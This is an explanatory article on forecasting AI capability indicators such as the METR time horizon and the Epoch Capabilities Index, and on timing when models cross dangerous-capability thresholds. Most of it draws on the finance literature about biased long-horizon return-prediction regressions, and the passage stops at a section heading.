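# Slow-moving AI capability indicators: forecasting trends and timing dangerous thresholds

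## What do AI capability indicators measure, and what would it mean to time a threshold?

An AI capability indicator is a number that tracks how much AI systems can do, or how much effort went into building them. Four are common: the computation used to train a model, the model's error when it predicts text, the length of task it can finish, and a combined score over many benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule). All four are slow-moving, meaning that their values change little from one reading to the next. The best value on record for each has also moved in one direction for years, which makes the trends easy to extrapolate.

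AI developers and some governments have written down capability levels, called thresholds, at which they would want new safeguards or limits. The crossing date is the date on which a model first reaches a threshold. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer who knew the crossing date a year ahead could have them ready. It is much less clear whether a smooth trend can be used to predict that date than whether the trend will continue.

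### Direction, level and date

Suppose an index stands at 150 today and has risen by about 10 points a year. Given the past data, any drift (average yearly rise) from 8 to 12 points is plausible.

A direction forecast is a prediction that the index will be higher in two years than it is now. This is close to certain, since every plausible drift is positive. A level forecast gives the index's value in two years, which is 170, or between 166 and 174 allowing for uncertainty about the drift. A date forecast gives the day on which the index reaches 180. That is three years away at 10 points a year, two and a half years at 12, and three years and nine months at 8. The same uncertainty therefore doesn't affect the direction forecast, but it shifts the level forecast by up to four points either way and spreads the date forecast over fifteen months. The date forecast also requires a reason to think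 that the danger starts at 180 rather than at 175 or 190, which the trend line doesn't provide.

Published work includes both of the harder kinds of forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) forecast a level. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on its capability scale, which would bring the score to about 4.4 by October 2028. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) forecast a date. Its naive extrapolation would have AI systems handling software tasks that take a person a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But a month is a milestone on the paper's own scale, and it would take a separate argument to show that reaching it is dangerous.

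### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Ten thousand A100s running at full speed for a hundred days would perform roughly 2.7 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

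Regulators like training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. But compute is an input to training, and Heim and Koessler concede that it is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

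Pretraining loss is a somewhat more direct measure of what a model can do. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Researchers calculate the loss on text held back from training by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next fragment, then averaging the results. A fragment given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one given a probability of one tenth adds 2.30. The loss falls as models improve. Some papers call this quantity log-perplexity. Readings are comparable only if the test text and the way it is split into fragments stay the same.

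Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which loss falls as compute increases. Lower loss also tends to go with greater capability, as Heim and Koessler note, but this is only a tendency. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small drop doesn't show which skill improved, and later stages of training change what a model can do after researchers have measured the loss.

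### The time horizon

The time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in human working time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer tasks, which takes eight hours, is to write custom code that makes a trading simulation run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each of those tasks. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

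Models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for each model:

*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. If β is 1, the odds of success are *h* to *t*. A model with a two-hour time horizon then has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task (odds of four to one) and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task (one to four). Kwa and colleagues found time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

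A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works; agents usually finish faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, who lacks the background that an employee on the project would have.

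Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human leaves out how rare the required expertise is. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, host Daniel Filan pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so about as quickly as other people multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, although the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, replied that leaving out rare expertise is deliberate. He said models could already answer questions that few people can answer but still failed at errands, and he hoped that task length would get closer to measuring "agency", the ability to carry a piece of work through.

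The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means a steady rate of doubling need not reflect steady progress.

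Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the record, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The note reports that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and describes the selection of tasks as an even larger source of uncertainty.

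METR has changed that selection more than once. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, though it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models design new AI evaluations and METR's staff grade the designs.

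### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models all score near 0% on it, later ones all score near 100%, and at either end it cannot separate a good model from a better one. The research group Epoch AI gets round this by stitching many benchmarks together into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model one capability number, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The expected score is

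*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

which is the same S-shape as before. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how fast scores climb around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of known scores. Release dates and compute play no part in the calculation, so the upward trend in the index is a finding about the scores.

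The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Scores are estimated jointly, so a model's score can change when new results for other models are added. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

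Ho and colleagues, whose paper supplied the method, acknowledge that one number per model is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their capability scores implied, and worse on one that uses images. From comparing the index with training compute, they also estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A limit fixed at a certain number of training operations therefore corresponds to a more capable model every year.

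### What counts as a dangerous threshold

Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are company documents on how they will identify and manage severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance a capability that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then assesses whether its models have it. The usual example from biology is a model that can help people with only basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. An assessor might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

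In cyber, the capability might be breaking into a well-defended company network, from the first probe to full control, without human help. In automated AI research, the worry is that a model could do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of its successors. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) judged that the model likely could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Even the 38 hard software tasks METR used were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability, and METR based its judgment partly on evidence that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

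All three examples describe in words what somebody could do with a model, rather than giving a score on the ECI or a number of hours. Anthropic, for instance, relies substantially on internal test suites and on monitoring for signs of acceleration to judge its own AI research threshold, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Legal limits on compute are numbers, and it is easy to predict when models will cross them, but Heim and Koessler want to use them only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs.

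### A parallel from the stock market

Finance researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A share's dividend yield is the past year's dividends divided by the price, so a $100 share that paid $3 yields 3%. The price-earnings ratio is the price divided by a year's profit per share, so if the same share earned $5, its ratio is 20. Dividends and profits change slowly, and the market usually moves by a few percent a month, so next month's ratio tends to be close to this month's. This property is called persistence and written ρ, with 1 as the extreme. If ρ is 0.98 a month and a ratio is above its average, 98% of the gap remains after one month and 78% after a year.

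That makes the ratio itself easy to forecast, but investors wanted to use it to forecast returns, meaning price gains plus dividends over the following years. They reasoned, sensibly, that a high dividend yield means a low price for the same dividends, and that people who buy at low prices should do better on average. Early results looked strong, especially over long forecast periods. While debating whether to believe them, researchers developed statistical tests that also apply to AI.

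In both fields, analysts take a series that is easy to extrapolate and use it to forecast something else. The comparison is imperfect because capability indices climb, while valuation ratios move more or less around an average. Economists can also check their forecasts against stock returns every month, whereas AI analysts have very few crossings of dangerous thresholds to learn from.

Both fields use regression, which finds the straight line that comes closest to a set of points. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date. The **slope** is the steepness of the line, here one doubling every 207 days, or about 1.8 doublings a year. Its **standard error** measures how much the slope would typically vary if researchers could collect fresh data of the same kind. The true slope should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of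 the time. Kwa and colleagues imitated fresh data by redrawing their tasks and runs 10,000 times, which gave a range of 166 to 240 days, or a standard error of about 0.17 doublings a year.

**R²** is the share of the variation in one quantity that the fitted line accounts for, between 0 and 1. When Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability score, R² was 0.85. But a high R² is easy to get when both quantities rise every year, so even a growing child's height would predict the time horizon well.

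The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that a test tries to reject, most often that the true slope is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least this far from what the null hypothesis predicts if it were true. Kwa and colleagues tested whether o3 was on the long-run trend and got a p-value of 0.006, so a gap that large would appear about six times in a thousand if it were. With share prices, the null hypothesis is that today's dividend yield has no bearing on later returns. With the time horizon, a slope of zero is some ten standard errors from the estimate, and nobody defends it. Rejecting it supports the forecast of direction but little else. A date forecast has to reject a tougher null hypothesis, that someone who watches the indicator predicts the crossing date no better than someone who ignores it.

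## Why do slow-moving predictors look strongest over long horizons?

Fama and French (1988), in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, used regressions on the dividend yield to predict returns on New York Stock Exchange shares from 1927 to 1986, over horizons from one month to four years. (A horizon in finance is the length of the period whose return is being predicted, and is unrelated to METR's time horizon.) The yield usually explained less than 5% of the variation in monthly or quarterly returns, but often more than 25% of the variation in returns over two to four years. John Campbell and Robert Shiller published a similar pattern in the same year.

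Fama and French gave a sensible explanation based on the yield's persistence. Shares that are cheap today tend to stay cheap for a while, so an investor who buys them can expect slightly better returns month after month. Over four years these small advantages add up, while the monthly surprises partly cancel. If the advantage were fully persistent, its contribution to the variance of returns would grow with the square of the horizon, whereas the contribution of independent monthly surprises would grow only in proportion to the horizon. Doubling the horizon would then roughly double R², as long as R² was still small. Fama and French also found that unexpected rises in the yield came with an immediate fall in prices and higher returns later, which makes the surprises cancel faster.

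Many economists came to regard the long-horizon results as the best evidence that returns are predictable. *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw, 2005) quotes a standard 1997 textbook in which Campbell, Lo and MacKinlay call their monthly results "rather unimpressive", with an R² that never exceeds 2%. They then report an R² of 14% at two years and 26% at four, and treat the increase as the striking fact.

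Fama and French themselves warned that long-horizon samples are small. The 20 years they set aside to check their forecasts contained only five separate four-year returns. The regression slope also tends to come out too high, even at a horizon of one month. Nelson and Kim (1993), in *Predictable Stock Returns*, pointed out that both problems make a predictor look more significant than it is.

### Why the slope comes out too high

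The usual model has two equations, one for returns and one for the ratio that is supposed to predict them:

*r(t+1) = a + b·x(t) + u(t+1)*

*x(t+1) = c + ρ·x(t) + v(t+1)*

Here *r* is the return, *x* is the ratio (such as the dividend yield or its logarithm), and *u* and *v* are surprises unpredictable from today's ratio. The investor wants to know the slope *b*, and ρ is the ratio's persistence.

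When share prices jump unexpectedly, the return is high and the dividend yield falls, because the price is in the yield's denominator. *Predicting returns with financial ratios* (Lewellen, 2004) reports a correlation of −0.955 between surprises in returns and surprises in dividend yield for 1946 to 2000.

This matters because regressions tend to underestimate ρ. Imagine a ratio that wanders with no tendency to return to any particular value. Fifty years of data will still have an average, and the ratio must have spent some of the time above it and some below. In hindsight it looks as though something pulled the ratio back towards the average, although the average is only a product of where the ratio happened to go. The expected error in the estimate of ρ is about

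*−(1 + 3ρ)/T*

where *T* is the number of periods in the sample. If ρ is 0.99 and there are 300 months of data, the error is −(1 + 2.97)/300, or −0.013, so the typical estimate is about 0.977. The difference sounds trivial, but a gap between the ratio and its average takes 69 months to halve if ρ is 0.99, and only about 30 months if it is 0.977.

Stambaugh, in *Predictive Regressions*, published in 1999, worked out what this error does to *b*. The argument is short. Split the surprise in returns into a part that moves with the surprise in the ratio and a remainder that doesn't:

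*u = γv + e*

The coefficient γ is the covariance of *u* and *v* divided by the variance of *v*. Both equations have the same *x* on the right-hand side. The error in the estimated *b* is therefore a weighted sum of the *u*'s, and the error in the estimated ρ is a weighted sum of the *v*'s with the same weights. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

*error in b = γ × (error in ρ) + noise*

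and, since the noise averages zero,

*expected error in b ≈ −γ(1 + 3ρ)/T*

For the dividend yield, γ is negative, so the expected error is positive. Even if the dividend yield had no bearing on returns, a researcher who studied many histories would find, on average, that high yields predicted high returns.

Lewellen's figures show how large the bias can be. Regressing monthly returns, in percent, on the logarithm of the dividend yield over 660 months gives a slope of 0.92, with a standard error of 0.48. A yield of 3.3% rather than 3.0% therefore goes with a return about 0.09 percentage points higher in the following month. The surprises in returns have a standard deviation of 4.07 and those in the log yield 0.043, so γ is about −0.955 × 4.07/0.043, or −90. The estimate of ρ is 0.997, so its approximate error is −(1 + 3 × 0.997)/660, or −0.0060. Multiplying this error by γ gives a bias of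 about 0.54, more than half the slope. This understates the bias, because the approximation becomes less accurate as ρ approaches 1. Simulations put the error in ρ at −0.008 rather than −0.006. Correcting for that error lowers the slope from 0.92 to 0.20 and raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.31.

The direction of the bias depends on the sign of γ. If a strong new AI model raised both a capability index and some measure of danger in the same month, γ would be positive and the estimated slope would tend to be too low. The formula assumes a series that moves around an average, so it doesn't apply directly to an index that climbs every year. Even for such an index, though, a persistent predictor and a short sample can make the estimated slope wrong on average, not just imprecise.

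### Five hundred and forty-one returns, or ten

Fifty years of monthly data contain ten non-overlapping five-year returns. Ten is very few for a regression, so researchers usually start a new five-year return every month. The first runs from month 1 to month 60, the second from month 2 to month 61, and the last from month 541 to month 600. This gives 541 overlapping observations from the same fifty years.

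Neighbouring observations are nearly identical. Two five-year returns that start a month apart share 59 of their 60 months, so their correlation is 59/60, or 0.98, even if monthly returns are independent. The dividend yield also changes little in a month, perhaps from 3.00% to 3.02%, so the second observation pairs almost the same yield with almost the same return. The overlap would do less harm if the yield changed a lot, because each new month would then test a different yield. A running record of the best AI model's score also changes slowly, since this month's record is usually the same as last month's.

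It is possible to work out how much the extra observations are worth. The effective sample size is the number of separate returns that would pin down the slope equally well. If returns are in fact unpredictable, the variance formula in Boudoukh and colleagues implies that

*effective sample size = T × J / (J + 2[(J−1)ρ + (J−2)ρ² + … + ρ^(J−1)])*

where *T* is the number of months in the sample and *J* is the number of months in the horizon. If ρ is 0, the bracket disappears and the sample is worth the full *T* observations. If ρ is 1, the denominator becomes *J*² and the sample is worth only *T/J*, so overlap adds nothing. For five-year returns in 50 years of data, the formula gives:

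| Monthly persistence of the ratio (ρ) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 205 |
| 0.9 | 37 |
| 0.98 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 |

Valuation ratios belong near the bottom of the table. At a persistence of 0.99, the 531 additional returns are worth about two.

Treating the 541 observations as independent is very misleading. When two quantities are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of *n* independent observations has a standard error of roughly 1/√*n*. An R² of 25% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which would be almost twelve standard errors from zero with 541 independent observations (standard error 0.04) but less than two with 12 (standard error 0.29).

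Researchers knew about overlap from the start and tried to allow for it. The ordinary standard error formula assumes that the regression's errors are unrelated. Hansen and Hodrick's 1980 method adds the estimated covariances between errors up to *J* − 1 months apart. Newey and West's 1987 method does something similar but gives less weight to the covariances between errors that are further apart. Both methods work in a large enough sample.

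Fifty years is a small sample for five-year returns, because the researcher has to estimate 59 covariances from only about ten separate periods. These estimates tend to be too low, for much the same reason as the estimate of ρ, and the declining weights in Newey and West's method reduce them further. Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, simulated both methods and found that they produced standard errors far too small when the horizon was long relative to the sample.

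Hodrick (1992), in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, measured the consequences for a version of the 1980 method that bears his name. He simulated 2,000 histories in which returns were unpredictable and calculated a t-statistic (the slope divided by its standard error) for each. In theory, only 5% of the t-statistics should exceed 1.645. In the simulations, 5% exceeded 1.97 at a one-month horizon, where nothing overlaps, largely because of the bias in the slope. That cutoff rose to 2.28 at one year, 2.68 at two years and 3.83 at four. At the four-year horizon, chance alone therefore produced a t-statistic of 3.5 or more, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence, more than 5% of the time.

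### The same pattern without any predictability

Boudoukh and colleagues showed that agreement among regressions at different horizons adds very little evidence, because the same chance events in the data affect them all. A defender of long-horizon results who grants that each regression is weak therefore gains little by pointing out that the slope is positive at one year and grows at two and five, with R² rising too.

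Suppose returns are unpredictable, but one year with an unusually high return happens to begin when the dividend yield is high. This coincidence counts once in the one-year regression. In the five-year regression, that year is part of five overlapping returns. Because the yield changes slowly, it was probably high at the start of most of them, so the same coincidence counts about five times.

For a dividend yield with an annual persistence of 0.953, the paper calculates that the estimated slopes at one and two years have a correlation of 99% when there is no predictability at all. The correlation between one and five years is 94%. It follows that a researcher who knows the one-year slope can say in advance roughly what the others will be. If the one-year estimate is *b₁*, the expected estimate at *J* years is

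*b₁ × (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(J−1))*

At a horizon of *J* = 5 years, the slope is 4.55 times the one-year slope, so R² should rise by a factor of 4.55²/5 ≈ 4.14.

Boudoukh and colleagues checked this with 100,000 simulated histories, each 75 years long. They matched the simulations to actual stock returns and dividend yields, except that they made returns unpredictable. The table compares the average increase in the simulations with the increase they found in US data for 1926 to 2004. All figures are multiples of the one-year value, and the simulated averages leave out histories in which that value was close to zero.

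| Horizon | Slope, simulated | Slope, actual | R², simulated | R², actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.93 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| 3 years | 2.80 | 2.98 | 2.88 | 3.07 |
| 4 years | 3.59 | 3.53 | 3.77 | 3.51 |
| 5 years | 4.32 | 3.99 | 4.61 | 4.02 |

The actual R² rose from about 5% at one year to 21% at five, the kind of rise that had impressed people. Simulations with unpredictable returns produce almost the same rise, and in two-thirds of the simulated histories the slopes grew steadily further from zero as the horizon lengthened. The predictor's persistence contributes much more to this pattern than Stambaugh's bias does. Setting the persistence, ρ, to zero reduced the share of histories showing the pattern to 6%, while removing the correlation between the two surprises, which causes the bias, reduced it only to 57%.

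Returns may still be predictable. Real predictability from a persistent ratio would also make slopes and R² grow with the horizon, as Fama and French had argued, so that growth can't show whether the predictability is real. The evidence has to come from the short-horizon estimate, which few people had found impressive. Similarly, if an analyst found that a capability index accounted for 5% of the variation in some measure of harm over a quarter and 40% over three years, the second figure would add little evidence to the first.

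One way to use several horizons at once is to look for slopes that break the expected pattern. Boudoukh and colleagues did this with a joint test of the null hypothesis that every slope is zero. The test gives little weight to slopes that grow in the usual proportions and a lot to slopes that don't. The p-value was 0.18 for the dividend yield and 0.39 for the earnings yield. But the test easily rejected the null for two newer predictors: the share of new financing that companies raise by issuing stock, and the net payout yield, which adds share buybacks to dividends and subtracts new share issues. Their slopes did not rise steadily with the horizon, which made the evidence for them stronger.

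### How the bias grows with the horizon

Stambaugh's formula covers a horizon of one period. For years, researchers who wanted to know the bias at longer horizons had to simulate it, and many didn't correct for it at all. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, derived a general version for the case in which returns are unpredictable:

*expected error in b ≈ −(γ/T) × [J(1 + ρ) + 2ρ(1 − ρ^J)/(1 − ρ)]*

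At a one-month horizon, the bracket reduces to 1 + 3ρ and the formula becomes Stambaugh's. With 600 months of data and a persistence of 0.99, the bracket is 3.97 at one month and about 209 at five years, so the bias is 53 times as large at five years. A real effect that faded at the same rate as the ratio would grow only about 45-fold between those horizons. A longer horizon therefore doesn't reduce the bias's share of the estimate, and may slightly increase it.

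At long horizons, the bias depends mainly on *J/T*, the forecast horizon divided by the sample length. Five-year returns in 50 years of data have roughly the same bias as ten-year returns in 100 years of data. Collecting more history therefore helps only if the researcher doesn't use it to make proportionally longer forecasts.

Boudoukh and colleagues also compared regressions on overlapping returns with regressions on non-overlapping ones. The overlapping regression was more biased at every horizon beyond one period, by up to about 20%, even though it had the larger sample. For a very persistent ratio, overlap therefore makes the estimate a little more precise but also a little more biased.

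R² is also biased upward, because it can't fall below zero and any chance relationship, positive or negative, raises it. In simulations of five-year returns, using a predictor with a monthly persistence of 0.95 and no real predictive power, the average R² was 30% with 25 years of data, 15% with 50 years and 7% with a century. Adding a modest amount of real predictability to the 50-year simulation raised the average only to 19%. With 50 years of data, a five-year R² of 20% is therefore close to what one should expect whether the predictor has modest power or none.

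They then applied the correction to US returns from 1947 to 2009, a sample the economist John Cochrane used in 2011 to argue that expected returns vary a great deal. The uncorrected slopes climb steeply as the horizon goes from one month to five years, but the corrected slopes are small at every horizon. This result depends on the assumption that the dividend yield follows the simple two-equation model and on an estimate of ρ extremely close to 1.

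### What survives better tests

Defenders of predictability had better methods of their own, and some of their results held up. Hodrick documented the failure of the older standard errors and proposed a replacement. If returns are unpredictable, the surprise in one month is uncorrelated with the surprise in any other, so there is no need to estimate dozens of covariances between overlapping errors. For a horizon of k months, his method instead multiplies each month's surprise by the sum of the dividend yields over the preceding k months. In simulations, the cutoff that 5% of t-statistics exceeded stayed between 1.92 and 1.99 at every horizon from one month to four years. It remained a little above 1.645 because the method doesn't correct the bias in the slope.

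Judged against these cutoffs, the dividend yield did not predict returns from 1929 to 1987 at horizons of one month or one year. Its t-statistic barely exceeded the cutoff at two years (1.96 against 1.95) and comfortably exceeded it at four (2.94 against 1.92). A joint test of all five horizons also rejected the null hypothesis. This is probably the best evidence that long-horizon tests detect predictability that short-horizon tests miss. But Hodrick got a weaker result when he instead used the sum of past dividend yields to predict a single month's return. The individual t-statistics were still significant at two years and beyond, but the joint test fell short of its cutoff. His simulations also assumed that the dividend yield eventually returns to its average, and he suspected that the cutoffs would change if it didn't.

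Britten-Jones and colleagues found a more general way to remove the overlap. A four-year log return is the sum of 48 monthly log returns, so the slope from a four-year regression is a weighted sum of monthly returns. By rearranging the weights, they get exactly the same slope from a regression of single monthly returns on a transformed version of the dividend yield. No two observations now share a month, so standard software gives much more reliable standard errors. Their method doesn't correct Stambaugh's bias, and they say it can't fix a model that is wrong to begin with.

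Stambaugh's correction subtracts the average error across all the samples that might have occurred, including many in which the estimate of ρ is much too low. Lewellen instead limited the possible bias using the sample that did occur. The estimate of ρ for 1946 to 2000 was 0.997, and the true value shouldn't be above 1, since the dividend yield would then tend to explode. The estimate can therefore be at most about 0.003 too low. Multiplying this by a γ of −90 gives a maximum bias of roughly 0.25, compared with the 0.72 that Stambaugh's correction removes, so the slope is at least 0.66.

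The standard error also falls, from 0.67 under Stambaugh's approach to 0.14, because most of the uncertainty in the slope came from uncertainty about ρ. The t-statistic is 4.67. So the same data and the same two equations give a p-value of 0.31 under Stambaugh's correction and less than 0.001 under Lewellen's. The results differ because Lewellen's test relies heavily on the assumption that ρ cannot exceed 1, which there are good economic reasons to accept. However, Lewellen used only monthly returns, to avoid the complications of overlap. His evidence supports the view that dividend yields predict returns, but not the view that this is clearest over long horizons.

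*Taking Stock of Long-Horizon Predictability Tests* (Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis, 2022) presents a later test that works without knowing how persistent the predictor is. In part of the calculation, it replaces the ratio with an artificial series built from the ratio's changes and chosen to be less persistent than a ratio with a ρ near 1. The test then has the right error rate whether the ratio returns to its average quickly, slowly or never, and it can handle several predictors at once.

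With monthly data, they found that four variables helped to predict the market's return at short horizons: the earnings-price ratio, the ratio of companies' accounting value to their market value, the Treasury bill rate, and the gap between long- and short-term interest rates. The dividend yield was not among them, though it had some predictive value in combination with the Treasury bill rate. The evidence weakened as the horizon grew, and for the four variables it disappeared in annual returns. With older standard errors, the same data would have shown highly significant predictability at long horizons. Their simulations suggest that the evidence weakened because a test with the correct error rate becomes less able to detect real predictability as the horizon lengthens. Neither the earlier appearance of growing predictability nor its disappearance at long horizons is therefore strong evidence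 about whether returns are predictable.

All of these tests measure how well a model fits past returns. Goyal and Welch's later work addresses a separate question, whether the predictors would have helped an investor at the time. The tests do show that a persistent indicator's predictive value, if it has any, is usually best established at the shortest horizon at which the effect can appear.

There are exceptions. Britten-Jones and colleagues point to studies of bond returns in which errors in monthly prices hide a pattern that is visible over a year. They also mention research on consumer spending, which may respond to changes in wealth only after several quarters because people are slow to adjust. An AI model's effects could also lag if people took a year or more to learn how to misuse it. Comparing a capability index with harms a year or two later would then make sense, but ten years of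 data would still contain only five separate two-year periods.

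## Why did predictors that fitted past returns fail on new data?

A regression on the years 1927 to 2005 uses the whole period to choose its slope. An investor in 1950 knew only the part up to 1950. Economists therefore also use an out-of-sample test, which repeats the forecasts that an investor could have made year by year. They usually forecast the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. The steps are:

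1. At the end of 1950, fit a line to all the data so far, pairing each year's return with the dividend yield at the start of that year.
2. Read off the return that the line implies for 1951, given the yield at the end of 1950.
3. Make a rival forecast for 1951, the average of all returns up to 1950.
4. At the end of 1951, record the error of each forecast, add the new year to the data, and start again.

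The historical average is the natural rival because it is what an investor would forecast if the dividend yield had no bearing on returns. The usual score is

*out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the regression forecasts) / (sum of squared errors of the historical average)*

A positive score means that the regression forecasts were more accurate, and zero means a tie. Ordinary R² can't be negative, because the researcher chooses the line after seeing the data and could always choose a flat one at the average. In a real-time test, the researcher must choose the line before seeing the data used to score it, so the score can fall below zero without limit.

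Here is an invented example with five years of data. Forecasting starts in year 3, since a line needs at least two points.

| Year | Yield at start | Return | Regression forecast | Average forecast | Squared error, regression | Squared error, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0% | | | | |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | | | | |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 16% | 4% | 81 | 9 |
| 4 | 6% | 9% | 12% | 5% | 9 | 16 |
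| 5 | 2% | 1% | −0.5% | 6% | 2.25 | 25 |

A line fitted to all five years fits well, with a slope of 2.3 and an R² of 76%. But after year 2 the investor had only two data points, and the line through them had a slope of 8, which implied a return of 16% for year 3. The actual return was 7%. The squared errors add up to 92.25 for the regression and 50 for the average, so the out-of-sample R² is 1 − 92.25/50, or about −85%. Without year 3 it would be +73%. The predictor may well be genuine, and the bad score comes from one forecast made with a badly estimated slope.

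In real tests, researchers wait about twenty years before making the first forecast, but some estimation error always remains. In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) point out that a useless predictor should score slightly below zero on average, because its estimated slope only adds noise to the forecast. A score of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has some value.

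### The record up to 2005

The best-known test of this kind is Welch and Goyal's *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2007). They collected the predictors that earlier papers had recommended, including valuation ratios, interest rates, inflation, stock market volatility and measures of how many shares companies issue. They ran the same tests on all of them, using yearly data that began as early as 1872 and ended in 2005.

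Of 17 regressions on yearly data, 12 were no longer significant even in-sample. The table shows some of the results. The R² values are adjusted for the number of coefficients, and the last column covers only 1976 to 2005.

| Predictor | Data from | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 1872 | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1872 | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
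| Book-to-market ratio | 1921 | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Business investment relative to capital | 1947 | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Net stock issuance | 1927 | 8.2% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
| Stock as a share of new financing | 1927 | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

A better in-sample fit did not mean a better forecast. The ordinary regression with the best in-sample fit, an R² of 13.8%, used nearly all the variables at once, and its out-of-sample R² was −139%. With so many slopes to estimate from a few decades of data, the regression mostly fitted coincidences that did not recur. Welch and Goyal also tried switching each year to whichever combination of variables had forecast best so far, but this gave an out-of-sample R² of −22.5%.

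Hindsight can easily get into a test that is supposed to exclude it. Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson had proposed a measure of how far consumer spending is from its usual relationship with wealth and income, but they had estimated that relationship from the full sample. With that version, the out-of-sample R² was 16.8%. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the relationship each year from the data available at the time, the R² fell to −4.3%. In an AI index such as the ECI, new results can also change the scores of old models, so a fair test needs the scores as they stood on the date of the forecast.

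### How much depended on a few years

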